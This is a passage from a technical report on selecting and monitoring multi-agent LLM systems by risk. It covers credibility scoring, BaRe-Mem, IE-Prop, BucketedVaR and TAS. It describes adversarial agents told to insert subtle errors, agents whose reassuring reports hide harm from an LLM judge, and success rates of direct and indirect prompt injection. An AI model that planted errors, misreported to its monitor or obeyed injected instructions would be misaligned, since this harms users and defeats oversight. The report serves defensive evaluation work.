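Upper bounds reduce this problem but don't remove it. For an agent chosen in advance, the true failure rate exceeds the 95% bound at most 5% of the time. But suppose all 20 agents truly fail in 15% of runs. Each has a 3.9% chance of no failures in 20 runs, but the chance that at least one agent has none is 55%. The selector would then choose an agent with an upper bound of 13.9% and a true failure rate of 15%.

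One correction is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of agents compared. With 20 agents, this raises the upper bound on risk for an agent with no failures in 20 runs from 13.9% to 25.9%. It is usually more informative to retest the chosen agent and estimate its risk from the new runs alone. Including the old runs would bias the estimate, because the selector favored agents that were lucky in them. If the operator rejects the agent after the second test and tries another, the bias starts to return.

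### Credibility scoring

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, developed a trust score, a running figure for an agent's reliability that the system updates after each task. SGTO-MAS uses a different trust update, which a later section explains. In credibility scoring, each agent starts with a default score such as 0.5, and the system repeats four steps for every question:

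1. The agents answer, in most versions after exchanging messages. The system combines their answers and gives more weight to agents with higher scores.
2. An evaluator, usually an LLM judge, gives the combined answer a reward r from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one.
3. The system estimates each agent's contribution c to the combined answer.
4. It updates each score as new score = old score × (1 + η × c × r), where η sets the speed of learning.

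An agent's score therefore rises when it contributes to a good answer and falls when it contributes to a bad one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues measure each agent's contribution in two ways. If the agents work separately and a formula combines their answers, they use the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in reward from adding an agent's answer to each possible subset of the others' answers. If the agents talk to each other, removing one would change what the others write, so computing the Shapley value would require rerunning the team for every subset. They instead have an LLM judge read the conversation and assign the contributions.

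The numerical examples in the paper follow a slightly different rule from the printed formula. In one example, five agents produced a wrong answer, so r was −1. The judge assigned two agents a contribution of 0.40, one agent 0.20 and two agents 0. Credibility scores fell by about 2% for the agents at 0.40, stayed the same for the agent at 0.20, and rose by about 2% for the agents at 0. These changes fit the formula if η is 0.1 and c is replaced by c − 0.2, where 0.2 is the average contribution. Under this rule, an agent gains credibility when it contributes less than average to a failure. The agent at 0.20 gave the team's wrong answer from start to finish but still ended with the highest score.

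The main experiments used teams of two honest agents and three instructed to insert subtle errors. All five agents ran on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The baseline was a coordinator that combined the same agents' answers without seeing any scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, credibility scores raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 team from 65% to 75.5%. The paper claims gains on every benchmark and with every model, but its results table includes a 7-point loss for a Mistral team on research questions.

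On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed around 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial. Simpler methods never exceeded 24%. Even 31% is low, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

Majority voting did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were adversarial. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the judge made mistakes when it assigned contributions to long chains of mathematical reasoning. Voting could succeed because the adversarial agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion. More persistent adversaries would probably have damaged the vote more, so the experiment does not show which method is safer against a hostile majority.

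The credibility score does not reflect how much evidence it is based on, so a new agent and an agent with 200 mixed results can both have a score of 0.5. Like ordinary routing, it also does not account for harm such as a privacy leak.

### BaRe-Mem: a record that depends on the question

A single score also hides differences between kinds of task. An agent may be reliable in chemistry and poor at programming, but keeping a separate record for each subject leaves few runs in each. In *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a central model can consult several other language models as advisors. For each new question, the method uses results on similar questions to estimate how likely each advisor's answer is to be correct.

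The method describes each answer by a vector that combines three things: which advisor gave it, how the central model represents the question internally, and how it represents the answer. A Bayesian linear regression then predicts +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It returns a prediction μ and a variance v, which measures the uncertainty about μ. The estimated probability that the answer is correct is

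p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no evidence, μ is 0 and p is 50%. When a result arrives, the prediction moves towards it by the fraction v / (1 + v) of the difference. Early results therefore have a large effect and later ones a smaller effect. The table works through a simplified case with invented numbers, where every question looks the same to the central model and v starts at 1.

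| Results so far | μ | v | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| One correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Two correct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Two correct, then one wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 59% |

BaRe-Mem uses these estimates to reduce the central model's attention to less reliable advisors. It also estimates whether the central model would do better alone. Feng and colleagues tested the method by replacing a growing share of the advisors' answers with convincing but wrong ones. The accuracies below are for Qwen3-14B as the central model on the harder group of benchmarks.

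| Method | No answers replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central model alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Majority vote of advisors | 64.1% | 24.5% | 1.2% |
| All advisors, no reliability record | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| All advisors, with reliability record | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| BaRe-Mem, with the option to work alone | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |

When all the advisors were bad, knowing which was the least bad did not help enough. Letting the central model ignore them did help, and the share of questions on which it consulted advisors fell from 90% to 21%. A selector likewise needs the option to reject the whole pool.

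Feng and colleagues also used BaRe-Mem to assign work within a team, which is closer to the selection problem in this report. A lead agent sent each of 6,404 sub-tasks from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, to one of seven workers. They compared BaRe-Mem with a count of each worker's past successes and with a method the paper calls "random routing". Despite its name, that method had the lead agent choose the workers itself, without a record.

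When the dataset's own evaluator checked each answer and allowed retries, teams using BaRe-Mem completed 51.9% to 55.0% of tasks, depending on the lead agent. This was 9.1 to 11.4 percentage points more than when the lead agent chose agents itself, but only 1.8 to 4.9 points more than when teams used success counts. Success counts alone improved completion by at least 4 points for every lead agent. The quality of the checking mattered more than the choice between BaRe-Mem and success counts. When the lead agent checked the answers instead, the completion rate of BaRe-Mem teams fell by 11.6 to 14.2 points.

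These results depend on unusually good feedback. After every sub-task, BaRe-Mem received the correct label for each worker it had tried, even in runs where nobody checked the answers. Workers it did not try received no update, so an agent with a poor start may have little chance to correct its record. Real operators will have fewer labels, but in the experiments with advisors, labels for about 170 questions, under 1% of the total, were enough for a clear improvement.

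The estimates are also less accurate at the extremes. When nearly all of an advisor's answers were wrong, BaRe-Mem still gave it a reliability of about 20%. Feng and colleagues explain that in a simple case like the one in the table, the estimate would never fall below 15.9%, however many times the advisor failed. By the same formula, it would never rise above 84.1%. The estimates can still rank agents usefully, but an operator should not read them as harm rates, especially where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

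### IE-Prop: how errors pass from one agent to the next

BaRe-Mem and credibility scoring rely on past tasks. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents IE-Prop, which instead uses a run that has just finished to estimate the probability that each agent's answer was wrong. These estimates come too late to guide the initial choice of agents, but the operator can use them to decide which runs to repeat or hand to a person.

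The method starts with a sign of uncertainty in the agent's own output, such as its stated confidence or the probabilities it gave to its words. A small neural network turns this into a local score b. Then IE-Prop looks at each message the agent received. From the question, the two agents' roles and what both of them wrote, a second network estimates two effects on the receiver's risk:

- δ₀, the effect if the sender was correct
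- δ₁, the effect if the sender was wrong

The method does not know whether the sender was correct, so it weights the two effects by the sender's own estimated risk s. For a receiver with one sender, the estimated risk is

r = σ(b + (1 − s) × δ₀ + s × δ₁)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. With several senders, the method adds the weighted effects of all of them. It then uses r as the sender's risk for the next agent in the sequence.

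In an invented example, b is −1.5, which alone would mean a risk of 18%, and the sender's risk s is 0.8. If the receiver simply repeated the sender's claim, δ₀ might be −0.5 and δ₁ might be 2. The total would be −1.5 + 0.2(−0.5) + 0.8(2) = 0, which raises the receiver's risk to 50%. If the receiver instead challenged the claim and corrected it, δ₁ might be −1. The total would then be −1.5 + 0.2(−0.5) + 0.8(−1) = −2.4, which lowers the risk to 8%. In PropUQ-MAS, an earlier method, a higher risk for the sender can never lower the estimate for the receiver.

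Ganguly and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers have estimates of 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random estimates give 0.5, and perfect ones give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not show that answers with an estimated risk of 10% are wrong 10% of the time.

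The experiments used teams of four agents running on small Qwen3 models, with questions in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. In 46 of 54 comparisons on the mathematics and medicine questions, IE-Prop had a higher AUROC than a version that used only the receiver's text. The average gain was about 0.05.

To measure the value of following risk over several steps, the researchers compared IE-Prop with a version that used only the immediate sender's local risk. In teams where each agent passed its work to the next, the detailed results show an increase from 0.631 to 0.655, a gain of 0.024, although the abstract gives 0.03. This means IE-Prop ordered about 66 of every 100 pairs correctly instead of 63. That may help decide which runs a person should look at first, but it is too weak to clear a run for a dangerous action.

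IE-Prop's advantage over PropUQ-MAS was also uneven. With the largest model tested (4 billion parameters), PropUQ-MAS did better in four of six comparisons for sequential teams. When Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on two sets of questions and tested it on the third, seven of nine comparisons showed no clear difference between the methods. PropUQ-MAS needs no training, so an operator without labelled runs from similar tasks has little reason to prefer IE-Prop.

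### Who labels the outcomes

All of these estimates depend on judging whether a run succeeded. This is easy on a dataset with known answers, but real tasks rarely have them. Human reviewers are expensive, so most evaluations use an LLM judge instead.

Even a fairly good judge can badly distort a low harm rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent causes harm in 2% of runs. The judge misses 20% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It will flag 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.5% of all runs, more than twice the true rate, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged runs will be harmless. If people label a sample of the same runs, the operator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them:

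true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (4.54 − 3) / (100 − 20 − 3), or 2%.

If the judge has the same error rates for every agent, the agents usually stay in the right order, although the differences between them shrink. The order can change when the judge misses more harm from some agents than from others. Suppose one agent causes harm in 4% of runs but writes such reassuring reports that the judge misses 70% of the cases. Another causes harm in 2% of runs, and the judge misses 10% of the cases. Without false alarms, the recorded rates are 1.2% and 1.8%, and a selector would choose the more dangerous agent. People have to label a sample of runs from each agent to find such differences.

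Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much their method depended on its judge. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with the smaller Llama 3.2, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 team on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contributions for a team of five. Even GPT-4o mini often accepted faulty programs as correct. On a sample of 50 programming problems, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved only 12% to 16%. A stronger judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues note that giving the task directly to that judge might then be better.

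The label also has to cover the whole run. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* points out that most safety benchmarks score only the final output or state, although many violations happen earlier. The paper proposes HarnessAudit, which checks the full sequence of actions for breaches of permissions and limits on where information may go. An operator can run these checks only if the system logs messages and tool calls as well as answers.

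Some harms can be labelled without an LLM judge. *EAIR* (2026), which studies risks in company workflows, uses small artificial environments where the researchers plant the facts that determine whether a violation occurred. A program must be able to confirm each audit finding against the record of the run. An operator could similarly place a fake customer record in a test system and search outgoing messages for it. This gives reliable labels for the violations the operator anticipated, and those labels can be used to measure an LLM judge's errors before relying on it for other violations.

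## Choosing a sequence of agents by its worst losses

When agents work one after another, a selector has to combine their separate risk estimates into one for the whole sequence, and it may have thousands of sequences to compare. Shabadi and Alur presented an algorithm for this problem, BucketedVaR, at ICLR in 2026. It divides a risk budget among the agents in a sequence, and searches for the sequence and division that together give the lowest limit on loss. They proved two theorems about the algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and similar control tasks. The paper mentions language-model agents only as an example.

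### Agent graphs and the loss of a path

In an agent graph, each edge is an agent. Edges meet at vertices, which are stages that the work has reached, such as "figures fetched". The graph has no loops, and each path through it is a workable sequence of agents. For the literacy chart, one path might include the agent that queries UNESCO and another the agent that queries the World Bank.

Each agent has its own loss function, and the loss of a path with m agents is the largest of their losses:

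L(path) = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

The maximum suits requirements that every agent has to meet. If a loss above 5 means that an agent disclosed personal data, a single leak puts the path's loss above 5, however low the other agents' losses are. The objective is the path with the lowest VaR at the risk budget α. As Shabadi and Alur explain in their conference slides, *Risk-Aware Agent Compositions*, this means that with probability at least 1 − α, every agent on the chosen path stays within that limit.

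When harms add up, choosing the path with the lowest maximum loss can be wrong. Suppose three agents on one path each leak 10 customer records, while on another path a single agent leaks 12. The first path has the lower maximum, 10 against 12, but leaks 30 records in total. Using the maximum also requires a common scale, on which a privacy loss of 3 is as bad as a safety loss of 3. Somebody has to set that scale before the search begins.

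### Splitting the risk budget

BucketedVaR examines agents one at a time, so it must derive the path's limit from the agents' limits. It uses the union bound (also called Boole's inequality), under which a team's harm rate cannot exceed the sum of its agents' harm rates. Here, harm means a loss above the limit.

Give each agent i a share αᵢ of the budget, so that the shares add up to α. Let qᵢ be the agent's VaR at its own share, which means that its loss exceeds qᵢ in at most a fraction αᵢ of runs. Let q be the highest of these limits. Then

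P(path's loss > q) ≤ P(L₁ > q) + … + P(Lₘ > q) ≤ α₁ + … + αₘ = α

The left inequality is the union bound, and the right one holds because q is at least as high as every qᵢ. The path's loss therefore exceeds q in at most a fraction α of runs, so its true VaR is q or lower. The derivation doesn't assume that the agents fail independently.

The idea comes from control engineering. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) credits Ono and Williams with introducing it under the name "risk allocation". *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses risk allocation to replace one constraint on a whole system with several smaller ones.

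Dividing the budget into equal shares can waste much of it. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal with optimised shares for a system allowed a 3% probability of failure. The true probability was far below 3% with equal shares and close to 3% with optimised shares. An agent selector that wastes budget in this way reports limits that are too high by different amounts for different paths, which can change the paths' order.

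### How BucketedVaR searches

BucketedVaR cuts the budget into d equal steps, called buckets, and works through the graph from the start. For every vertex and every amount of budget spent so far, it stores the lowest limit it has found and the partial path that achieves it. It fills in each entry as follows:

1. It considers every agent that leads into the vertex, and every way to divide the budget between that agent and the agents before it.
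2. It looks up the stored limit for the agents before it.
3. It runs the new agent many times on the outputs of the stored partial path, sorts the losses and reads off the agent's limit at its share of the budget.
4. It takes the higher of the two limits, and stores the result if it is the lowest so far.

The entry for the last vertex and the full budget is the answer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The graph has a start vertex, an end vertex and one intermediate vertex on each of two paths. Agents A1 and A2 form path A, and agents B1 and B2 form path B. The budget is 0.10, in steps of 0.05.

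| Agent | Limit at budget 0 | Limit at budget 0.05 | Limit at budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| A2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

With a budget of 0, an agent's limit is its highest loss in any run. There are three ways to split a budget of 0.10 between two agents, and for each split, the path's limit is the higher of the two agents' limits.

| Split (earlier agent / later agent) | Path A | Path B |
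|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0.10 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.05 / 0.05 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.10 / 0 | 3 | 7 |

Path A does best when A1 gets the whole budget, because A2, whose loss never exceeds 3, needs none of it. Path B does best with equal shares. BucketedVaR therefore compares 3 for path A with 4 for path B and returns path A. A selector that always used equal shares would compare 8 with 4 and return path B.

Path A is the better choice here. A path's VaR is at least as high as the VaR of each of its agents at the full budget, because the largest loss on the path is at least as large as any one agent's loss. This gives a floor of 3 for path A (the higher of 2 and 3) and 4 for path B (the higher of 4 and 1). Both floors equal the limits from the best splits, so those limits are exact. An operator can compare floors and limits on a real graph in the same way, and where the two are close, the union bound overstates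 the path's VaR only slightly.

BucketedVaR's advantage over testing every path grows quickly with the number of stages. The earlier example had ten stages with three candidates each, which gives 59,049 sequences. With 100 buckets, BucketedVaR keeps at most 101 partial paths per stage and tries three agents after each, so it needs at most 2,730 batches of runs if it reuses its samples. With 20 stages, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, but it needs at most 5,760 batches.

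### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 deals with the risk that the reported limit q is too low. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned path stays at or below q in at least a fraction 1 − α − γ of runs, where

γ = |V| × √( ln(2(d + 1)²|V|² / δ) / (2n) )

Here |V| is the number of vertices, d the number of buckets and n the number of sampled runs behind each estimate. The slack γ allows for sampling error, and it grows with the size of the graph because the errors for separate agents add up along a path. The logarithm allows for the number of estimates the program compares, since some will look good by luck.

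For the four-vertex graph with 100 buckets, 10,000 runs per estimate and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is about 15.7. Dividing it by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.028. The slack is four times that, or 0.11, which is larger than the budget of 0.10. The operator asked for a limit that holds in 90% of runs, but the guarantee covers only about 79%.

The slack shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1.26 million runs per estimate. A graph with only four agents would need about 5 million agent runs. At a hypothetical one cent per run, those runs would cost about $50,000, not including the cost of judging their outcomes.

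The proof supports a slightly tighter bound than the theorem states. The errors add up over the agents on the path, so the multiplier can be the number of those agents instead of the number of vertices in the graph. With two agents, the slack falls to 0.056, and a slack of 0.01 takes about 314,000 runs per estimate, which is still far too many for most users of language models.

It takes fewer runs to use BucketedVaR only to find a path, then run that path afresh from start to finish and count how often its loss exceeds the limit. This checks one path against one limit, so it needs no allowance for thousands of comparisons. About 2,500 fresh runs are enough to measure a rate near 10% to within just over one percentage point.

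Theorem 2 bounds the opposite error, a limit that is too high. If the agents' losses are independent, then as the number of runs and buckets goes to infinity, q is at most the (1 − α + α²/2) quantile of the best path's loss. With α = 0.10, this is the 90.5% quantile, slightly above the 90% quantile the operator asked for.

The reason is that independent agents all stay within their limits with probability (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αₘ), which can be slightly more than 1 − α. Two agents with shares of 0.05 both stay within their limits in 0.95², or 90.25%, of runs. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) had found an excess of this order (the square of the budget) in planning problems. There is no excess when failures are mutually exclusive, as when a vehicle that hits one obstacle cannot hit the other.

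Half a percentage point of probability can still mean a large difference in loss. Suppose two independent agents each have a loss of 10 in 5.1% of runs and 0 otherwise. At least one of them has a loss in 9.9% of runs, so the path's true VaR at a 10% budget is 0. For BucketedVaR to report 0, each agent would need a 5.1% share of the budget. Those shares total 10.2%, which exceeds the budget, so BucketedVaR reports a limit of 10.

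When the records show only whether harm occurred, it is simpler and better to add up the agents' harm rates along each path than to use VaR. The selector then chooses the path with the lowest total, which any standard shortest-path algorithm can find. By the union bound, a path's harm rate is at most its total. VaR at a 10% budget cannot rank a path that causes harm in 1% of runs against one that causes harm in 9%, because it is 0 for both.

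### Tests on control agents

Shabadi and Alur used agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each agent controlled a simulated body for part of a longer task, and the next agent took over where the previous one stopped. In three of the four benchmarks, the loss was the negative of a reward for reaching a target while avoiding danger. In the fourth, BoxRelay, the loss was the number of time steps the player carried a box on a limited battery.

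Their main experiment compared BucketedVaR with a program that measured every path separately, using 10,000 samples for each method. They then ran the chosen paths another 10,000 times. The table gives the results for a budget of 10%, where a perfect limit would hold in 90% of fresh runs.

| Benchmark | BucketedVaR's limit | Limit from testing every path | Fresh runs within BucketedVaR's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
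| DroneNav (fly past obstacles) | −0.330 | −0.330 | 89.8% |
| 16-Rooms (cross a grid of rooms) | −0.0135 | −0.0135 | 91.2% |
| Fetch (pick up and move an object with a robot arm) | 0.348 | 0.339 | 90.9% |
| BoxRelay (carry boxes between rooms) | 176 | 175 | 90.9% |

BucketedVaR found the same best path as the exhaustive program on every benchmark, but the graphs were small, which weakens this evidence. Fetch had two paths and 16-Rooms had 16. The accuracy of the limits is more impressive. For 16-Rooms, with 13 vertices and 100 buckets, the slack in Theorem 1 is 0.39 at 95% confidence, so the theorem guarantees that the limit holds in only 51% of runs. In the test it held in 91.2%, because these benchmarks were far from the worst case that the theorem has to cover.

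The search also divided the budget unevenly. The eight agents on the 16-Rooms path received 16%, 0%, 10%, 23%, 19%, 11%, 7% and 14% of it, where an equal split would have given each 12.5%.

Another experiment varied the number of samples and buckets at the same 10% budget. As the samples increased from 500 to 10,000, the share of fresh runs within the limit soon settled near 91%. The number of buckets mattered more for long paths, and the estimates for 16-Rooms were poor with few buckets. With five buckets, at most five of its eight agents can receive any budget, so the limit has to cover the worst sampled run of the other three.

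To test longer sequences, Shabadi and Alur joined up to five copies of the 16-Rooms path, for a total of up to 40 agents. The limits stayed accurate, but the researchers drew the runs for each copy separately. This made the copies independent, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a mistake by the first agent affects the other 39.

The last experiment dropped independence. It used artificial losses with no agents behind them, each a mixture of one random number common to all and one of its own:

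Lᵢ = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) Xᵢ

C and the Xᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Shabadi and Alur report that the limits are reasonable up to a "correlation level" ρ of 0.5 and break down at 1. But the usual correlation between two such losses is ρ², so a level of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.25.

The breakdown makes the reported limit too high, which is the cautious direction. At ρ = 1, all agents have the same loss in every run. Five such agents would each get a 2% share of a 10% budget, which gives a limit of 2.05 instead of the correct 1.28. The path would exceed the reported limit in 2% of runs instead of 10%.

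### When the CVaR estimate mixes two paths

Shabadi and Alur also use BucketedVaR to approximate CVaR, the average of VaR over all budgets up to α. The algorithm has already stored a limit for each of d budgets from α/d up to α, and they average these limits. But it minimises the limit separately at each budget, so the limits may come from different paths.

In the four-agent example, at a budget of 0.05, the best splits give a limit of 8 for path A and 6 for path B.

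| Budget | Path A | Path B | Value BucketedVaR stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 6 | 6 (from path B) |
| 0.10 | 3 | 4 | 3 (from path A) |
| Average | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The estimate of 4.5 mixes values from both paths and is the CVaR of neither. An operator who read it as the CVaR of path A, which the algorithm returned for VaR, would have the wrong figure and the wrong path, since path B has the lower average. Using more than two buckets does not prevent the mixing. Mixing either lowers the estimated risk or leaves it unchanged, because an average of the lowest values at each budget can never exceed the lowest average of any single path. The averaging also starts at α/d, which leaves out the very worst runs and lowers the estimate a little further.

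A selector can correct this by computing the average separately for each path that BucketedVaR stored for the last vertex. Running those paths again is better still, because it also removes the error from the union bound. The correction is incomplete because a path that comes a close second at every budget may have the lowest CVaR but never be stored.

In the experiments, the CVaR estimates were mostly close to those of the exhaustive program. For BoxRelay at a 10% budget, the estimate was 210.96 time steps, compared with 210.61 from the exhaustive program. Mixing does no harm when one path is best at every budget, which is likely in graphs with so few paths.

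The DroneNav figures are harder to interpret. In the VaR results, 95% of fresh runs had a loss of −0.328 or less. In the CVaR results, only 87% had a loss below about 17.6, a far higher value. These results cannot both be true of the same path and the same loss function.

### Applying the method to language-model agents

Theorem 2 requires the losses to be independent. Shabadi and Alur argue that this holds when losses measure how an agent behaves rather than how well it does the task, and they say this is true of all their benchmarks. BoxRelay looks like an exception, because an agent's loss there includes the time the previous agent spent carrying the same box.

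Language-model agents are probably further from independence, because each one reads what the previous one wrote and they often run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this in 18,000 runs where one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which at least one did.

For a simple sequence, this makes the limits too cautious rather than unsafe. Suppose two agents each fail in 5% of runs, and their failures have the 90% overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues found. At least one agent fails in 5.3% of runs, but the union bound allows for 10% because it counts shared failures twice. A path whose agents fail together therefore gets an inflated limit and may rank below a path that is actually worse.

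Records of joint behavior reduce this waste. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a linear program, a standard optimization method, to find the lowest success rate a whole sequence could have, given how often its agents succeeded together. In a test with four agents, this minimum was 24.6% using records for single agents and pairs, and rose to 41.2% when records for groups of three were added. If an operator can run the complete sequence, counting its failures directly is simpler.

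A harder problem is that one agent's output can change the next agent's risk. Theorem 2 assumes that an agent has the same loss distribution on every path that contains it. In an invented example, two retrieval agents lead to the vertex "figures fetched". One has a limit of 1 at every budget but returns messy tables, and the other has a limit of 2 and returns clean ones. The coding agent that follows has a limit of 8 with messy tables and 2 with clean ones. BucketedVaR stores only the retrieval agent with the lower limit, so it discards the path with clean tables and ends with a limit of 8 instead of 2.

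Theorem 1 still holds, because the algorithm measures the coding agent on the tables it will receive. The reported limit of 8 is valid, but the path is a poor choice. The operator can avoid this by giving the two kinds of table separate vertices, "messy figures fetched" and "clean figures fetched", so that the search keeps both options. Each such division enlarges the graph and adds computation to the search, and the operator must know in advance which differences will matter.

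Losses are also harder to measure for language-model agents. A simulator can measure a robot's distance from an obstacle exactly, but Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that language-model agents may have no well-defined loss function, and that LLM judges and human labels are expensive and noisy. Errors in the labels add up along a path in the same way as real risk. Suppose that a judge wrongly reports a loss of 10 in 3% of harmless runs. A path of three agents that never cause harm needs a budget of 9% to cover these false alarms, so a 10% budget gives it a limit of 0. A path of four such agents needs 12%, so its limit rises to 10. The selector would choose the shorter path although both are harmless. The slack in Theorem 1 covers only sampling error, so judging more runs in the same way would not help.

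### Leaving task score out of the objective

Shabadi and Alur describe the problem as completing the task while avoiding violations, but their objective contains only the loss. This makes no difference in DroneNav, because they built the benchmark so that both alternatives can complete the task with certainty. In 16-Rooms and Fetch, the loss itself partly measures whether the agent reached its target. But a loss that measures only privacy or safety does not penalize an agent for failing the task. An agent that refuses every request never leaks a record, so a path of such agents would have zero loss and the search would select it.

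The simplest remedy is to remove paths with an unacceptable task score from the graph before searching it. This requires testing the remaining paths end to end, because an agent's task score depends on the input it receives.

BucketedVaR also always returns a path, even when every path is bad. In Fetch, a loss above zero means that an agent failed its part of the task. The better of the two paths had a limit of 0.031 at a 20% budget, so it failed in roughly a fifth of runs or more. An operator should set the highest acceptable limit in advance and, when no path meets it, defer by handing the task to a person or stopping.

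Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, do include task score, and they tested their method, TAS, on language models. TAS checks the steps of a workflow as it runs and does not choose among agents. It maximises task score while keeping the run's total risk score within a fixed limit. Before each step, TAS generates several possible outputs, scores the risk of each and averages the highest scores, giving most weight to the very highest. If the result fits within what is left of the limit, the step goes ahead. If not, TAS tries a different action, and after a few rejections (three, for example) it ends the run with a safe standard response. Because TAS adds risk scores together instead of taking the largest, it suits harm that accumulates.

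The main test used prompt injection. The attacker's instructions were either in the user's request (direct) or in material returned by a tool (indirect). The figures below are averages over Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. In the last version, TAS averaged all the sampled losses instead of only the highest ones.

| Version | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Task score without an attack |
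|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% | 61.8% |
| TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% | 63.6% |
| TAS with the plain average | 78.9% | 46.8% | 58.9% |

TAS cut successful attacks by 41% and 39% by these figures, although the text of the paper gives 48% and 70%. With the plain average, it protected the agents barely better than no defence. This is the closest evidence with language models that focusing on the worst outcomes matters, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. A plain average is never higher than the average of the worst outcomes, so it lets more steps through with the same allowance, and a tighter allowance might have recovered some of the protection. But a looser check would not explain why the task score also fell, from 63.6% to 58.9%, so the choice of measure probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

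## Choosing a team for each request by trust and exposure

An agent graph suits work that passes from one agent to the next. When several agents work on the same request, the selector has to choose a set of agents, and the safest set can depend on the request. An agent that reads web pages may be a good choice for a question about public holidays but a poor one when a page could contain planted instructions. SGTO-MAS (Jamshidi, June 2026) therefore scores the threats in each request before it chooses a team. Its search method is adapted from Gorilla Troops Optimization, the "GTO" in its name.

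### Scoring the request and the agents

SGTO-MAS first scores each request from 0 to 1 on four dangers: prompt injection, invented facts that spread between agents, misuse of tools, and data leakage. These scores form a threat vector, which it combines into one figure for the request, Ω. For example, suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's web page to be sent to the finance department. If the scores were 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, with equal weights, Ω would be 0.425.

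Each agent then gets an exposure score E, which estimates how vulnerable it is to the threats in this request. An agent that will read the supplier's page has a high exposure, and one that only checks the arithmetic has a low one. SGTO-MAS combines exposure with the agent's trust score T:

suitability = T / (1 + E)

An agent with a trust score of 0.8 and an exposure of 0.6 has a suitability of 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.50. It ranks below an agent with a trust score of 0.6 and an exposure of 0.1, whose suitability is 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.545. On a harmless request, where both exposures are 0, the first agent would rank higher, with a suitability of 0.8 compared with 0.6.

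Exposure cannot exceed 1, so it can at most halve an agent's suitability. The formula therefore moves a vulnerable agent down the ranking but cannot exclude it. For example, an agent with a trust score of 0.9 and the highest possible exposure still has a suitability of 0.45, more than an agent with a trust score of 0.4 and no exposure.

One of the risk formulas also needs correcting before use. Jamshidi gives the probability that an agent obeys a planted instruction as σ(a × s), where a is the agent's susceptibility, s is the attack's strength, and σ is the function IE-Prop uses to turn a total into a probability. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 50% even when the request contains no attack. Subtracting a constant inside the brackets would fix this; a constant of 4, for example, lowers that probability to 1.8%.

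### What counts as a good team

SGTO-MAS rates each possible team with an objective called fitness. Written with weights w₁ to w₉, it is

fitness = w₁(attack suppression) + w₂(trust) + w₃(compatibility) + w₄(quality) − w₅(hallucination risk) − w₆(tool-misuse risk) − w₇(leakage risk) − w₈(cost) − w₉(number of agents)

Trust is the average of the team members' trust scores, compatibility reflects how well they have worked together before, and quality is an estimate of how good their answers will be. Jamshidi kept the weights the same for every request. Another measure, "collective intelligence", combines the agents' diversity, how well they complement each other, and how much they agree.

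The team must also include at least one reasoner to work out an answer, one verifier to check it, and one tool agent, which may carry out only approved operations. Planners, which break a request into steps, are optional. The team's total cost must stay within a budget, and its agents' exposures must not add up to more than a set maximum. If that maximum is 1.0, a team with exposures of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 is not allowed because they total 1.1, but replacing the agent at 0.6 with one at 0.1 brings the total down to 0.6.

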